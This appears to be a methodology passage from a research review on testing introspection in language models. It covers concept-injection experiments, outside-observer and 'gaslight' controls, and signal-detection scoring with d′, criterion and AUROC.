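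The experimenter collects everything the system can read when it answers: the instructions, the item, any worked examples, and any text the system has already written. The experimenter then gives this material to outside observers, who answer the same question about the system. People are good at spotting answers that follow from common sense or tone. Another language model may respond to phrases that are common in training text. A simple classifier, trained on some of the items and tested on the rest, can pick up regularities that no reader would mention, such as false items being two words longer on average. If the experimenter has trained a disposition into a model, the model before that training is an especially good observer because it has the same general knowledge and tendency to agree. Plunkett and colleagues made this comparison.

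The experimenter should rewrite or discard any item that observers sort correctly much more often than chance, and discard any that they nearly always get wrong. If the items they get wrong are kept, common sense will be misleading on most of the remaining items, and a system that combines common sense with some real self-knowledge may score no better than chance.

The published observer score should come from new observers who judge the final items. The observers who helped select the items will score close to chance on the remaining ones partly because the experimenter removed those they guessed well. Experimenters should report the system's score beside the new observers' score, as in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which includes an observer that sees only the text.

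In an injection experiment, the text before the answer is the same whether or not the researcher injects anything, so observers who see only that text can't tell the trials apart. Cues appear once the model starts writing. The researcher can cut each answer off just before the model claims to detect something and ask observers to guess the concept from the remaining text.

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the effect of a single visible word by replacing the scripted "Ok" near the start of the conversation with the name of the injected concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. With an injection at one of the earlier layers, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. Naming improved more than detection at every layer in both models. An experimenter who scored only naming would have credited the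 models with knowledge that they could have got from the conversation text.

### How much the observers should know

Nisbett and Wilson's observers were given only a one-line summary of each fact about the job applicant. In another study from their review, people memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Observers' guesses about which pairs would have such effects correlated strongly with the participants' own beliefs, but not with the real effects. Both groups were wrong here, whereas both were right about what influenced judgements of the applicant's intelligence. The difference between the groups would be about zero in both cases, so readers need the separate scores to tell an easy question from one that nobody could answer.

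By August 2026, critics on internet forums were complaining that studies of machine self-report cite Nisbett and Wilson but leave out the observers Nisbett and Wilson used. They point out that if a model predicts its own behaviour with 70% accuracy, a stranger who has read its transcripts might do so too. The complaint is fair about many experiments. It matters more for tests in which a model describes its habits or predicts its choices than for simple injection tests, where observers who see only the prompt are bound to score at chance.

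In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues gave their observer far more information than Nisbett and Wilson gave theirs. They asked models from the GPT and Llama families about answers the models had not yet given. One question was what the second character of the model's response would be if somebody asked it for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model would have said "Togo", the correct answer is "o". Without special training, the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer to that type of question. An observer who knows only the most common answer can still score high. For example, if a model usually continues number sequences with an even number, someone who knows only that can predict it most of the time.

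Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on kinds of task absent from the training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. For the comparison, they fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally stronger. The method did not work for behaviour that depends on long outputs, such as writing a story.

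This advantage is good evidence that Llama used information specific to itself. It could have silently worked out its answer, "Togo", and read off the second letter. Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation and regard it as a natural explanation. GPT-4o can't run Llama's computation, so it would do worse even if Llama represented nothing about itself. Blandfort and Pawar's models, which had no such training when they made their predictions, had almost no advantage over one another. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues warn in *Me, Myself, and π* that evaluations often confuse introspection with general world knowledge or with self-simulation carried out in text.

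Song, Lederman and colleagues set a higher standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same or less computation. In their experiments on sampling temperature, models could appear to introspect by a looser definition and still fail this one. No experimenter can try every such method, so a pass is provisional. But the standard makes it unreasonable to test only against another large model, because if a small classifier does as well as the system, the system's answers are not evidence of special access.

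### Labels that a classifier can predict from the text

Singh and colleagues applied small classifiers to two published experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own activations. In the first, by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama models read short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers trained a probe on the activations to pick out ethical violations and used its output to divide new sentences into two groups. The model saw some sentences with their group labels and predicted the groups of others. Although the labels came from the activations, a model could predict most of them just by reading the sentences, because a probe trained to find ethical violations will mostly group sentences by whether they describe one.

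Singh and colleagues removed this cue by shuffling the ethics labels before training the probe. The shuffled probe still measures a definite property of the activations, so a model that could read its activations might in principle learn to predict the new groups, but understanding the sentences no longer helps. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell from well above chance to near what a model would score by always naming the larger group. They used up to 499 labelled examples in the prompt and ran 100 repetitions for the smaller model and 50 for the larger.

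The drop doesn't prove that the models had no access to the original states. Their access could be selective, just as a person may be able to report anger but not the average activity of a random set of neurons. Singh and colleagues claim only that the original success did not require access.

Ji-An and colleagues also made labels without any ethics training, using the direction along which the activations varied most. For these labels, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier as an outside observer. Its input was the average of each sentence's word vectors, taken before the network had processed them. With 100 to 400 training sentences, the classifier matched or beat the model's own predictions.

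The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicts between what a model knows and what a prompt says. A model might know that Paris is the capital of France and read that it is Rome. The researchers scored how strongly each answer was present in the activations, sorted the scores into three groups, and had the model predict the group. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only two names from each example, with none of the surrounding prompt. On test sets where chance is 0.33, the accuracies were:

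| | Llama 3-70B, true answer's strength | Llama 3-70B, false answer's strength | Gemma-3-27B, true answer's strength | Gemma-3-27B, false answer's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Classifier given the subject and the false answer ("France", "Rome") | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Classifier given both answers ("Paris", "Rome") | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

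The classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, so the table doesn't fairly compare how well they learn. It does show that the names contain enough information for a classifier to reach the models' scores. Singh and colleagues suspect that the useful cue is how common a name is.

An experimenter can rule out such cues by changing the model's internal state and leaving the text alone. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, using a nine-sentence version of a task from Hahami and colleagues in which a model has to identify the sentence where the change was applied. The text is the same wherever the change is applied, so an observer who sees only the text will be right one time in nine (11.1%). The base version of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, was right 89.6% of the time at its best setting.

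### A false item that is as unusual as a true one

Keeping the text the same across trials does not remove every rival cause. A model in Lindsey's experiment could still be detecting only that its state is unusual, and sham trials can't reveal this because nothing unusual happens in them.

Singh and colleagues tested for this with what they call the gaslight condition, in which only the prompt pushes the model towards a concept. Before describing the experiment, the prompt tells the model about twenty times, in different words, to think and talk about the concept. One sentence is "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept. The correct answer to a question about injection is still no, but a model that detects only strangeness should say yes both here and on injection trials.

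They tested five open models with 32 concepts, including sushi, justice and Zurich. To find each model's best layer and injection strength, they ran 500 trials for each combination, then repeated the best combination with 250 trials per concept. They ran 500 trials per concept in the gaslight condition. For every model except Gemma, they injected the vector only over the final question, because continuing the injection during the answer made the output unintelligible.

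In the two-way version, the model could answer only that there was an injection or that there was not. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B gave few false alarms on sham trials and detected a fair share of injections, much as Claude had in Lindsey's experiment. They also reported injections on gaslight trials. For the other three models, the rates of reported injection were:

| Two-way version | Nothing altered | Concept injected | Concept pushed by the prompt |
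|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

The first two columns alone would make Gemma look like a detector that misses many injections but never gives a false alarm. The third column shows that it was more than four times as likely to report an injection when the concept came from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B rejected nearly everything, so its low rate on gaslight trials is no evidence that it could tell injected concepts from prompted ones.

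A model might have a reasonable excuse for these false alarms. If somebody orders it to be obsessed with sushi and then asks whether they have put a thought into its mind, "yes" is a natural answer, even though the prompt describes injection as a change to neural activity. The three-way version deals with this by adding "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer and telling the model that each kind of trial makes up a third of the total. Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows under one of the two prompts (a few answers were invalid):

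| Three-way version, Llama-3.1-70B | Said "nothing" | Said "injection" | Said "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Concept injected | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Concept pushed by the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When Singh and colleagues injected a concept, the model attributed the interference to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. Under the other prompt, it favoured "injection" throughout and performed near chance. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma-3-27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' success in the two-way version is compatible with a general sensitivity to irregularity.

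The table contains a slight hint that Llama-3.1-70B could distinguish injections from concepts that came from the prompt. In trials where it reported some interference, it called the interference an injection 52% of the time when there was one and 38% of the time when the concept came from the prompt. The rates varied so much between concepts that this difference may mean little.

The three-way version has a problem under the outside-observer test, because anybody who reads the prompt can identify every gaslight trial by its twenty sentences about sushi. By guessing on the rest, a reader with no access to the model would be right on 67% of trials overall. Llama-3.1-70B was right on 45%. It said that nothing had happened on more than half of the gaslight trials, which is a failure to use the text, not a failure of self-knowledge. Its poor score is therefore weak evidence that it can't detect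 injections. Singh and colleagues claim only that the two-way result fails to show that it can. If a later model did well on the three-way version, the experimenter would have to leave out its correct answers on gaslight trials, because the model could get them right by reading the prompt.

The two kinds of interference also differed in strength. Gemma reported an injection far more often on gaslight trials than on injection trials, while Llama-3.1-70B detected interference less often on gaslight trials. To match them better, an experimenter could vary the number of sentences in the gaslight text until it makes the model bring up the concept in an unrelated conversation as often as the injection does.

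A weaker visible oddity can have no effect. When Lederman and Mahowald put the stray "Bread." into the conversation and injected nothing, neither of their models reported an injection. This counts against the idea that any oddity will make a model answer yes, although one stray word is a much weaker oddity than twenty sentences.

Some experiments give visible content and injected content separate places in the answer. In one prompt, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ask the model for the main object in a picture, then whether there was an injection, then a word for the injected concept. In another of Lindsey's experiments, models could copy a sentence and also name a thought he had injected over the same words. All the models did substantially better than chance, so injected content doesn't simply overwrite what a model has read. Unlike the gaslight condition, though, neither experiment tests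 whether a model can tell if something strange came from the text or from an injection.

### Whether noticing something strange is introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect score on the three-way version would not establish introspection in the strong sense, because a report can depend on a model's activations without being about them. When a model calls a film review positive, for example, its answer depends on its activations, but nobody regards that as introspection. They say strong introspection requires a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state, such as "my normal processing has been disturbed".

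Accuracy can't establish this. Suppose injections make activations unusually large, and a simple rule produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever their size passes a threshold. The rule would be right nearly every time. Singh and colleagues compare such a mechanism to the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, which bends with temperature. Saying the strip represents the temperature adds nothing to the explanation of how it works.

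Rubin and colleagues found that a very simple mechanism would be enough for the nine-sentence task. They trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from OLMo's activations just before the model answered. The probe reads the activations, so it is not an outside observer, but its score measures how easy the information is to find. In the released model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time. Early in training, when the model itself answered at chance, the probe was already right 98.3% of the time. Before training, when the weights were still random, it scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% in a check with shuffled labels. An injection therefore leaves a trace that spreads through the network even if the network has learned nothing. Rubin and colleagues say that this does not rule out introspection, and they have not shown that the model uses the same trace as the probe.

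Lindsey defends a functional definition, under which a report counts as introspective because of what it depends on and how. He also requires the model to register a fact about its state before putting it into words. A model would fail this requirement if a researcher stimulated it so that it tended to say "love", asked what it was thinking about, and it began "I am thinking about" and then said "love" without having recognised anything. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought is a harder test, because the push towards "love" does not by itself produce a yes. Lindsey thinks the model must have registered something to pass, even if only that the thought was unusual in the context. He accepts that his evidence for this step is indirect.

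Lederman and Mahowald likewise treat the detection of an unidentified anomaly as a form of introspection, and they argue that this fits leading theories in philosophy and psychology. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detection does not reduce to a single direction in the activations and that it depends on components about 70% of the way through the network. A single threshold is therefore too simple an explanation for the model studied, although a large collection of detectors could still lack any second-order representation.

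The functional reply is good support for the claim that a model can notice unusual processing. Introspection has no agreed definition, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define it functionally. But the reply doesn't support the claim that a model recognises an injection if the model also says "injection" when the cause is a paragraph about sushi. Gaslight trials also put the model in an unusual state, so an experimenter testing whether a model detects unusual processing can't count them as false items. A yes on a gaslight trial doesn't show that the model noticed this state either, because it may only have read the strange paragraph.

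Singh and colleagues list evidence that would support a second-order representation. The model should respond to various kinds of abnormal processing and use the information for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. Its reports should also depend on the injection itself, not on a side effect. For example, an experimenter who suspects that a model responds to the size of its activations can enlarge them without injecting a concept, and inject a concept while keeping their size normal. A model that relies on size will answer yes for the enlarged activations and no for the injected concept.

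## Scoring: telling discrimination from uniform rejection

A system that answers no to every item gets every false one right. If 80 of 100 items are false, it scores 80% regardless of their content. Accuracy can also rank a system that discriminates below one that rejects everything. Suppose another system accepts 80% of true items and 70% of false ones, so it has at least a slight ability to tell them apart. On the same 100 items, it accepts 16 of the 20 true ones but rejects only 24 of the 80 false ones, so it scores 40%, half the score of the system that always answers no.

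If half of the items are true, rejecting every item gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. But accuracy still depends on both how well a system separates true items from false ones and how readily it says yes.

### Discrimination and bias

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate discrimination from a general tendency to say yes or no. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas. The theory assumes that each item gives the system some evidence that the item is true, and that the system says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. True items produce more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so some false items produce more than some true ones. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms. A system can get more hits without more false alarms only if the evidence for true and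 false items overlaps less.

The measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for true items and for false items, in standard deviations. The measure of bias, c, is the distance from the criterion to the neutral point halfway between those averages. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) - z(F)

c = -[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about -1. Excel computes it with NORMSINV. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination. A positive c means a bias towards answering no, and a negative c means a bias towards answering yes.

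Suppose an experimenter gives 50 true and 50 false descriptions to each of four copies of the flat-choosing model:

| Hypothetical copy | True items accepted | False items accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 | -2.33 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 2.33 |
| Lenient | 40 | 35 | 55% | 0.32 | -0.68 |
| Cautious | 20 | 3 | 67% | 1.30 | 0.90 |

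For the cautious copy, H is 0.40 and F is 0.06. Their z values are -0.25 and -1.55, so d′ is 1.30.

The cautious copy discriminates best, even though it misses 30 of the 50 true descriptions. Of the 23 descriptions it accepts, 20 are true (87%). The lenient copy accepts 75, of which 40 are true (53%), hardly better than picking descriptions at random. If both copies used a neutral criterion with their discrimination unchanged, the cautious one would accept about 37 true and 13 false descriptions, and the lenient one about 28 and 22.

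Fifty items of each kind are enough to show that the cautious copy discriminates, but not enough to show that the lenient one does. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for d′ of 0.65 to 1.96 for the cautious copy and -0.22 to 0.86 for the lenient one.

Lindsey's score, the success rate minus the false-alarm rate, is simpler but does not remove bias. The cautious copy would score 0.34 with its current criterion and 0.48 with a neutral one, although its ability to tell true from false would be the same. Subtraction can therefore make a cautious model look less perceptive than it is. Stanislaw and Todorov list it among the measures that confound discrimination with bias.

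d′ is independent of bias only if the evidence follows normal curves with the same spread for true and false items, and yes-or-no answers cannot show whether it does. An experimenter can check by collecting graded answers, such as ratings from 1 to 6 or the probability of "yes". Each possible cut-off on the scale gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs produces a curve, the receiver operating characteristic. AUROC is the area under it.

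AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a system that cannot discriminate and 1 for a perfect one. With only yes-or-no answers and equal numbers of true and false items, AUROC equals accuracy, so it is 0.55 for the lenient copy and 0.67 for the cautious one. These values are too low because most comparisons are ties. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, graded answers would give about 0.59 and 0.82.

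### Rates of zero and one

The formulas don't work for the two copies that give the same answer to everything, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. There are two common corrections. The 1/(2N) rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 - 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind the rate. The table above uses this rule for the first two copies. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of true items and to the number of false items, even when no rate is 0 or 1. It would change the lenient copy's score to 0.31 and the cautious copy's score to 1.24.

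Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the rules by simulating 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of discrimination, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and its average estimate was always too low, whereas the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule's average estimate was only 0.56.

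Both rules can make a system that nearly always says no appear to discriminate. Suppose a model rejects all 20 true items and all 80 false ones. The log-linear rule changes its hit and false-alarm rates from 0 to 0.024 and 0.006, which give a d′ of 0.52, and the 1/(2N) rule gives 0.54. The apparent discrimination comes entirely from the unequal numbers of items. Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers avoid this by setting d′ to 0 when both rates are 0 or both are 1.

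A single yes can cause a similar problem. If a model accepts one of 50 true items and none of 50 false ones, the log-linear rule gives a d′ of 0.44, while the AUROC is 0.51. Experimenters should therefore use equal numbers of true and false items, and distrust any d′ well above zero when the AUROC is close to 0.5.

### A large test that found no discrimination

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026), Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California applied these measures to eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each trial began with an ordinary test question, such as a school arithmetic problem. Ferrara altered part of the model's activations while it processed the question, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. Unlike Lindsey's vectors, the alterations did not represent known concepts.

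A model's answers had to pass three comparisons. The first was with a sham trial on the same test question. The second was with a random vector, which Ferrara adjusted until it changed the next-word probabilities as much as the real alteration did. Earlier studies had used random vectors of the same size as the real ones, but a random vector usually disrupts the model less at a given size, which makes the real alteration easier to notice. The third comparison was with an observer, an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the visible text.

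No model's answers distinguished alterations from shams. The largest comparison had 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials, from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The pooled AUROC was about 0.5007, because the models reported a change only 0.14 percentage points more often on altered trials than on sham trials.

The two models reached this result by giving opposite answers. In a smaller comparison that covered all eight models, Qwen denied any change on every altered and sham trial that Ferrara could score, while Mistral reported a change on 94.9% of altered trials and 89.5% of shams. Mistral's d′ was 0.37 over 74 pairs in that comparison, a possible sign of weak detection, but only 0.02 over the 3,646 pairs in the larger one.

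Pooling models with such different biases can hide discrimination. In the large comparison, Qwen and Mistral had d′ values of 0.017 and 0.022, but the pooled value was 0.004. The effect is negligible here but can be larger. Suppose the cautious copy, with rates of 0.40 and 0.06, has a counterpart that is biased towards yes, with rates of 0.94 and 0.60. Each has a d′ of 1.30, but their pooled answers have a d′ of 0.88. It is safer to compute d′ for each model and then average.

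#### Showing that an effect is negligible

An ordinary significance test cannot establish that a model does not discriminate, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. A very large experiment can also detect an effect far too small to matter, as with Ferrara's pooled d′, whose 95% interval excludes zero. An equivalence test is more useful because it tests whether the effect is smaller than a given margin. It consists of two one-sided tests, one that AUROC is below 0.5 plus the margin and one that it is above 0.5 minus the margin.

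Ferrara reported the smallest margin that the data supported, rather than choosing one in advance. Any advantage over chance was below 0.11 percentage points of AUROC at the 5% significance level, and below 0.15 points at the 0.01% level. For a flat-choosing copy that accepted 25 of 50 true items and 25 of 50 false ones, the smallest margin supported would be about 8 points. Reducing that margin to 1 point would require about 3,400 independent items of each kind.

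The narrow margin is weak evidence of what the models might be able to detect. A model that always answers no has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 with no variation, so its answers easily pass an equivalence test. Qwen supplied about two thirds of the pairs in the large comparison. The test shows that the yes-or-no answers carried almost no information about the alteration, but not whether the models lacked that information or only failed to express it. Qwen's stated confidence, for instance, did differ between altered and sham trials.

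#### Checking that there was something to detect

Ferrara trained linear probes on the activations to test whether the alteration left a trace. At the altered layer, the probes distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. At the later layers tested, they made no errors on the 48 held-out examples. When Ferrara shuffled the labels and retrained each probe 200 times, none of the retrained probes did as well as the real ones.

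The failure therefore occurs somewhere between the activations and the answer. But Rubin and colleagues found that a probe could often locate an injection even in a network with random weights, which cannot report anything. So the models may not have had a usable signal to withhold.

To check that the procedure could detect success, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations, using 400 altered and 400 sham examples. The copy was then correct on all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials, with random directions not used in its training. Its d′ was 5.15, the highest value possible with 100 trials of each kind under the 1/(2N) rule.

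This known positive shows that the procedure does not block a correct report. But it covers only one kind of alteration at one layer, and a nearly perfect model can't show whether the procedure would detect a weak ability. An experimenter could test that by stopping a copy's training when it is right only 60% of the time.

#### What the null result covers

In the eight-model comparison, Ferrara altered one site, the main stream of activations at layer 16. A further 19,520 measurements covered six depths and two other kinds of component, but only in three models. Impact matching succeeded only for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's random disturbance changed the output about 40% more than the real alteration did, and for the other six models, the random vectors were matched only for size. The observer was also the weakest of the three Ferrara planned. This weakness matters less for a negative result, since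 models that can't beat a weak observer would not beat a strong one.

The random disturbances complicate the conclusion. Phi-4 reported a change on 58.0% of trials with a random disturbance and 29.5% with the targeted alteration, and seven of the eight models showed a difference in the same direction. Phi-4 said yes about as often on shams as on targeted alterations, so the random disturbance did affect its answers. It may have detected the disturbance, or the disturbance may have made it less likely to answer no. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking false questions under the same disturbance.

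Ferrara also instructed every model to answer in a fixed data format. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B, though not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. Ferrara's result is strong evidence about how small models answer this question about these alterations, but it doesn't contradict the studies in which larger models reported injected concepts.

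### Why systems lean towards no

Language models may not share the acquiescence that people show in surveys. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, and found no systematic tendency to agree. The models judged legal texts, for example whether a contract clause was valid. In the neutral wording, they chose between two labels such as "Valid" and "Void". When the question became "Is this clause valid?", all five rejected the description 31% to 203% more often in English.

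The paper's counts suggest that the models lean towards rejecting the description, whether that means saying yes or no, although the paper concludes that they lean towards the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, judged 3,394 English items in each of three wordings. It rejected the description 479 times in the neutral wording, where it chose between labels, and 1,391 times when a rejection meant saying no. When the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a rejection meant saying yes, and it rejected the description 2,004 times. All five models rejected the description more often in both yes-or-no wordings than in the neutral one.

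This is the harder bias to deal with in a self-report test, because rewording the question so that "yes" means rejection would not remove it. However, the evidence is limited. The study used only legal texts and one prompt per wording, and it found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

A model can also answer "no" by default when asked about its own states. *qwen introspection*, a blog post about injecting concepts into a small Qwen model, attributes the model's denials to post-training that taught it that it can't introspect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looked for this default inside Gemma3-27B, using a tool that breaks the network's activity into thousands of features. The researchers selected the 200 features that most strongly promoted "No" over "Yes" and called them gates. Gates tend to be most active when nothing has been injected. An injection suppresses them through many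 earlier features, each of which responds to particular disturbances.

Resetting the gates to their normal activity during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their reduced activity into runs without an injection made the model report injections up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that most promoted "Yes" had almost no effect in either test. The model therefore seems to say yes when its default no is switched off, rather than when something pushes it towards yes.

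This finding supports the idea that detection has a real mechanism, but it also resembles the weakening of "no" answers that Sridharan described. Many gates are generally active when the model answers no to a question. If an injection makes them less active, the model might also say yes to a false question, so the false-question control is still needed.

A model that answers no by default may still be able to discriminate. In OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, both traits appeared at the same stage of training. Versions saved after pretraining and after fine-tuning on example replies gave many false alarms. After preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the false-alarm rate fell to nearly zero and the model detected some injections. In the researchers' own runs, training on 5,000 such pairs gave a detection rate 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm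 rate. Training on the better replies alone gave a detection rate 13.5 points below it.

#### Removing the direction behind refusals

The researchers suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma3-27B's activations, detection at a moderate injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

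It is hard to say how much of this change is better discrimination and how much is a lower criterion. The altered model has a d′ of 1.81. The original model's d′ depends on its true false-alarm rate, which can't be determined from the observed 0%. If the true rate was 1%, its d′ was 1.09, and removing the direction improved discrimination. If the true rate was about one in 850, its d′ was already 1.81, and only the criterion changed. Either rate could produce no false alarms in 100 or 200 sham trials. In both cases, the original model's 10.8% hit rate understates how often its state contained information it could have reported.

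The same study trained a single vector to improve the model's reports, using 400 concepts and the correct answers. When permanently added to the model, the vector raised detection of 100 other concepts by 74.7 percentage points without causing any false alarms. A lower criterion is a less likely explanation for this gain, because lowering the criterion enough to raise detection that much would normally cause some false alarms.

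### Preventing a habit of no from passing as recognition

#### True items that the system should accept

The simplest remedy is to include as many true items as false ones. Easy true items, such as "You compare the rents in the listings", show whether the system can say yes at all. In an injection experiment, a true item in the same format can be "Did the researcher say that some trials contain an injection?" If a system rejects the true items too, its rejection of the false items is not evidence that it recognized them as false.

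The experimenter can decide before the test that a system's other answers count only if it accepts, say, 90% of the easy true items. The pass mark for recognition should then depend on the harder items, because a system that accepts every easy true item and rejects everything else has shown only that it can answer yes.

#### Forced choice

Another remedy is to present a true description and a false one together and ask which is correct. The system cannot reject both, so its criterion for saying yes no longer matters. The score is the share of correct choices, which, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, should equal the AUROC from graded answers. The cautious copy would therefore choose correctly about 82% of the time and the lenient one about 59%. The copies that accept or reject everything would also have to choose, and might turn out to discriminate better than their constant answers suggested.

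In a forced choice, a model may prefer whichever option comes first, so the experimenter should present each pair in both orders. A correct choice also does not show that the model would have accepted the true description alone, so it is best to use both forced choice and single descriptions.

The question format can change the result. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B detected and named an injected concept on 20% of trials under Lindsey's procedure, but its performance collapsed when it had to identify the concept in a multiple-choice question. If the model had recognised the concept, picking it from a list should have been easier than naming it unprompted.

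Asking where an injection occurred is another kind of forced choice. In *Introspection via localization* (2025), small models had to pick which of five sentences contained an injected thought, and they did better than chance. Godet, who ran the experiment, suggests that small models may be able to detect injections but be biased against reporting them. A forced choice would reveal that ability.

This forced-choice task removes the bias towards answering no, but it doesn't rule out other causes of a correct answer. A reader of the post repeated it with Qwen2.5-14B, which picked the injected sentence 90.2% of the time. When the reader injected nothing and instead translated one sentence into French, the model picked that sentence 87.2% of the time. When one sentence contained an injection and another contained typing errors, it picked the one with errors 93.8% of the time. The model seems to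 pick whichever sentence stands out most, so forced-choice tasks need decoys as well.

#### A choice that includes "none"

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) used a similar task with ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one word or at none, and the model answered with a label or "none". They read the answer from the probabilities of the first output word. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Gemma-3-12B gave the right position on 66.0% of injected trials and "none" on 87.8% of unaltered ones. Both figures are for concepts the researchers had selected because the model located them well.

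The task is only partly a forced choice, because the model can answer "none" instead of choosing a location. With digits as labels, Llama-3.1-8B located 71.6% of injections and correctly answered "none" on 70.0% of unaltered trials. With letters, it located only 45.8% of injections but correctly answered "none" on 96.7% of unaltered trials. At least some of the drop in location accuracy probably comes from a stronger tendency to answer "none" rather than a poorer ability to locate injections.

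The "none" option also affects how to read the study's control with random vectors. The models located these vectors on only 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of trials. Zou and colleagues conclude that random vectors essentially fail to produce localisation, since guessing among ten positions would give 10%. But a model that usually answers "none" cannot reach 10% by guessing. Llama named a position on 24.9% of these trials and was right about 27% of the time when it did. When Qwen3-4B named a position, it was right about 25% of the time. Both figures are well above 10%, so these two models seem to have had some information about where the random vectors were.

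An experimenter can turn the task into a forced choice by ignoring "none" and counting the most probable of the ten positions as the model's answer. The original answers, with "none" included, can still be used to measure how often the model reports an injection when there isn't one.

The study's main findings about the network also suggest that the two scores measure different things. One group of 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, mainly influenced whether the model named a position or answered "none". One or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers combined the first group's activity from an injection at one word with the later heads' activity from an injection at another, the models named the later heads' word on about 38% to 40% of trials and the other word on 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the first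 group to its normal activity, the models often answered "none" even though the later heads still carried information about the injection's location.

#### Known positives

A known positive, meaning a system that has learned to make the report correctly, shows whether the test itself could be causing a poor score. In the flat-choosing experiment, the experimenter could train another copy to judge descriptions of its preferences on some of the attributes, then test it on the rest. Plunkett and colleagues successfully trained models to report the weights they give to attributes, which suggests that this is possible. The known positive has to receive the same items, prompt and answer format as the other copies.

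If the trained copy also rejects everything, the items may be unclear or the prompt may discourage yes answers, and the experimenter should fix the test before concluding anything about the untrained copies. If the trained copy succeeds, the test can register a correct report, whether or not that report involves recognition. Uniform rejection by an untrained copy then reflects something about that copy rather than a fault in the procedure.

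## When the score and the spoken answer disagree

In Hedberg's emotion experiment, Qwen3-235B kept answering "FALSE" to descriptions that it scored above the alternatives. An experimenter would have counted these as rejections from the words alone, but as preferences from the scores alone. Most self-report experiments can record more than one kind of response, and these often disagree.

### What an experimenter can read

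| Channel | What the experimenter reads | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer | The "yes" or "no" that the model writes | A habit of giving the same answer to everything |
| Numerical rating | A number for how well a description fits | Favourite numbers |
| Stated confidence | How sure the model says it is of its answer | Anything that makes the model less sure in general |
| Free text | The model's own words, which a person or another model sorts into categories | A lenient or badly informed grader |
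| Answer probabilities | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word | Different starting gaps on different questions |
| Classifier on the activations | A separate program's guess, made from the network's internal numbers | Information that the model itself never uses |

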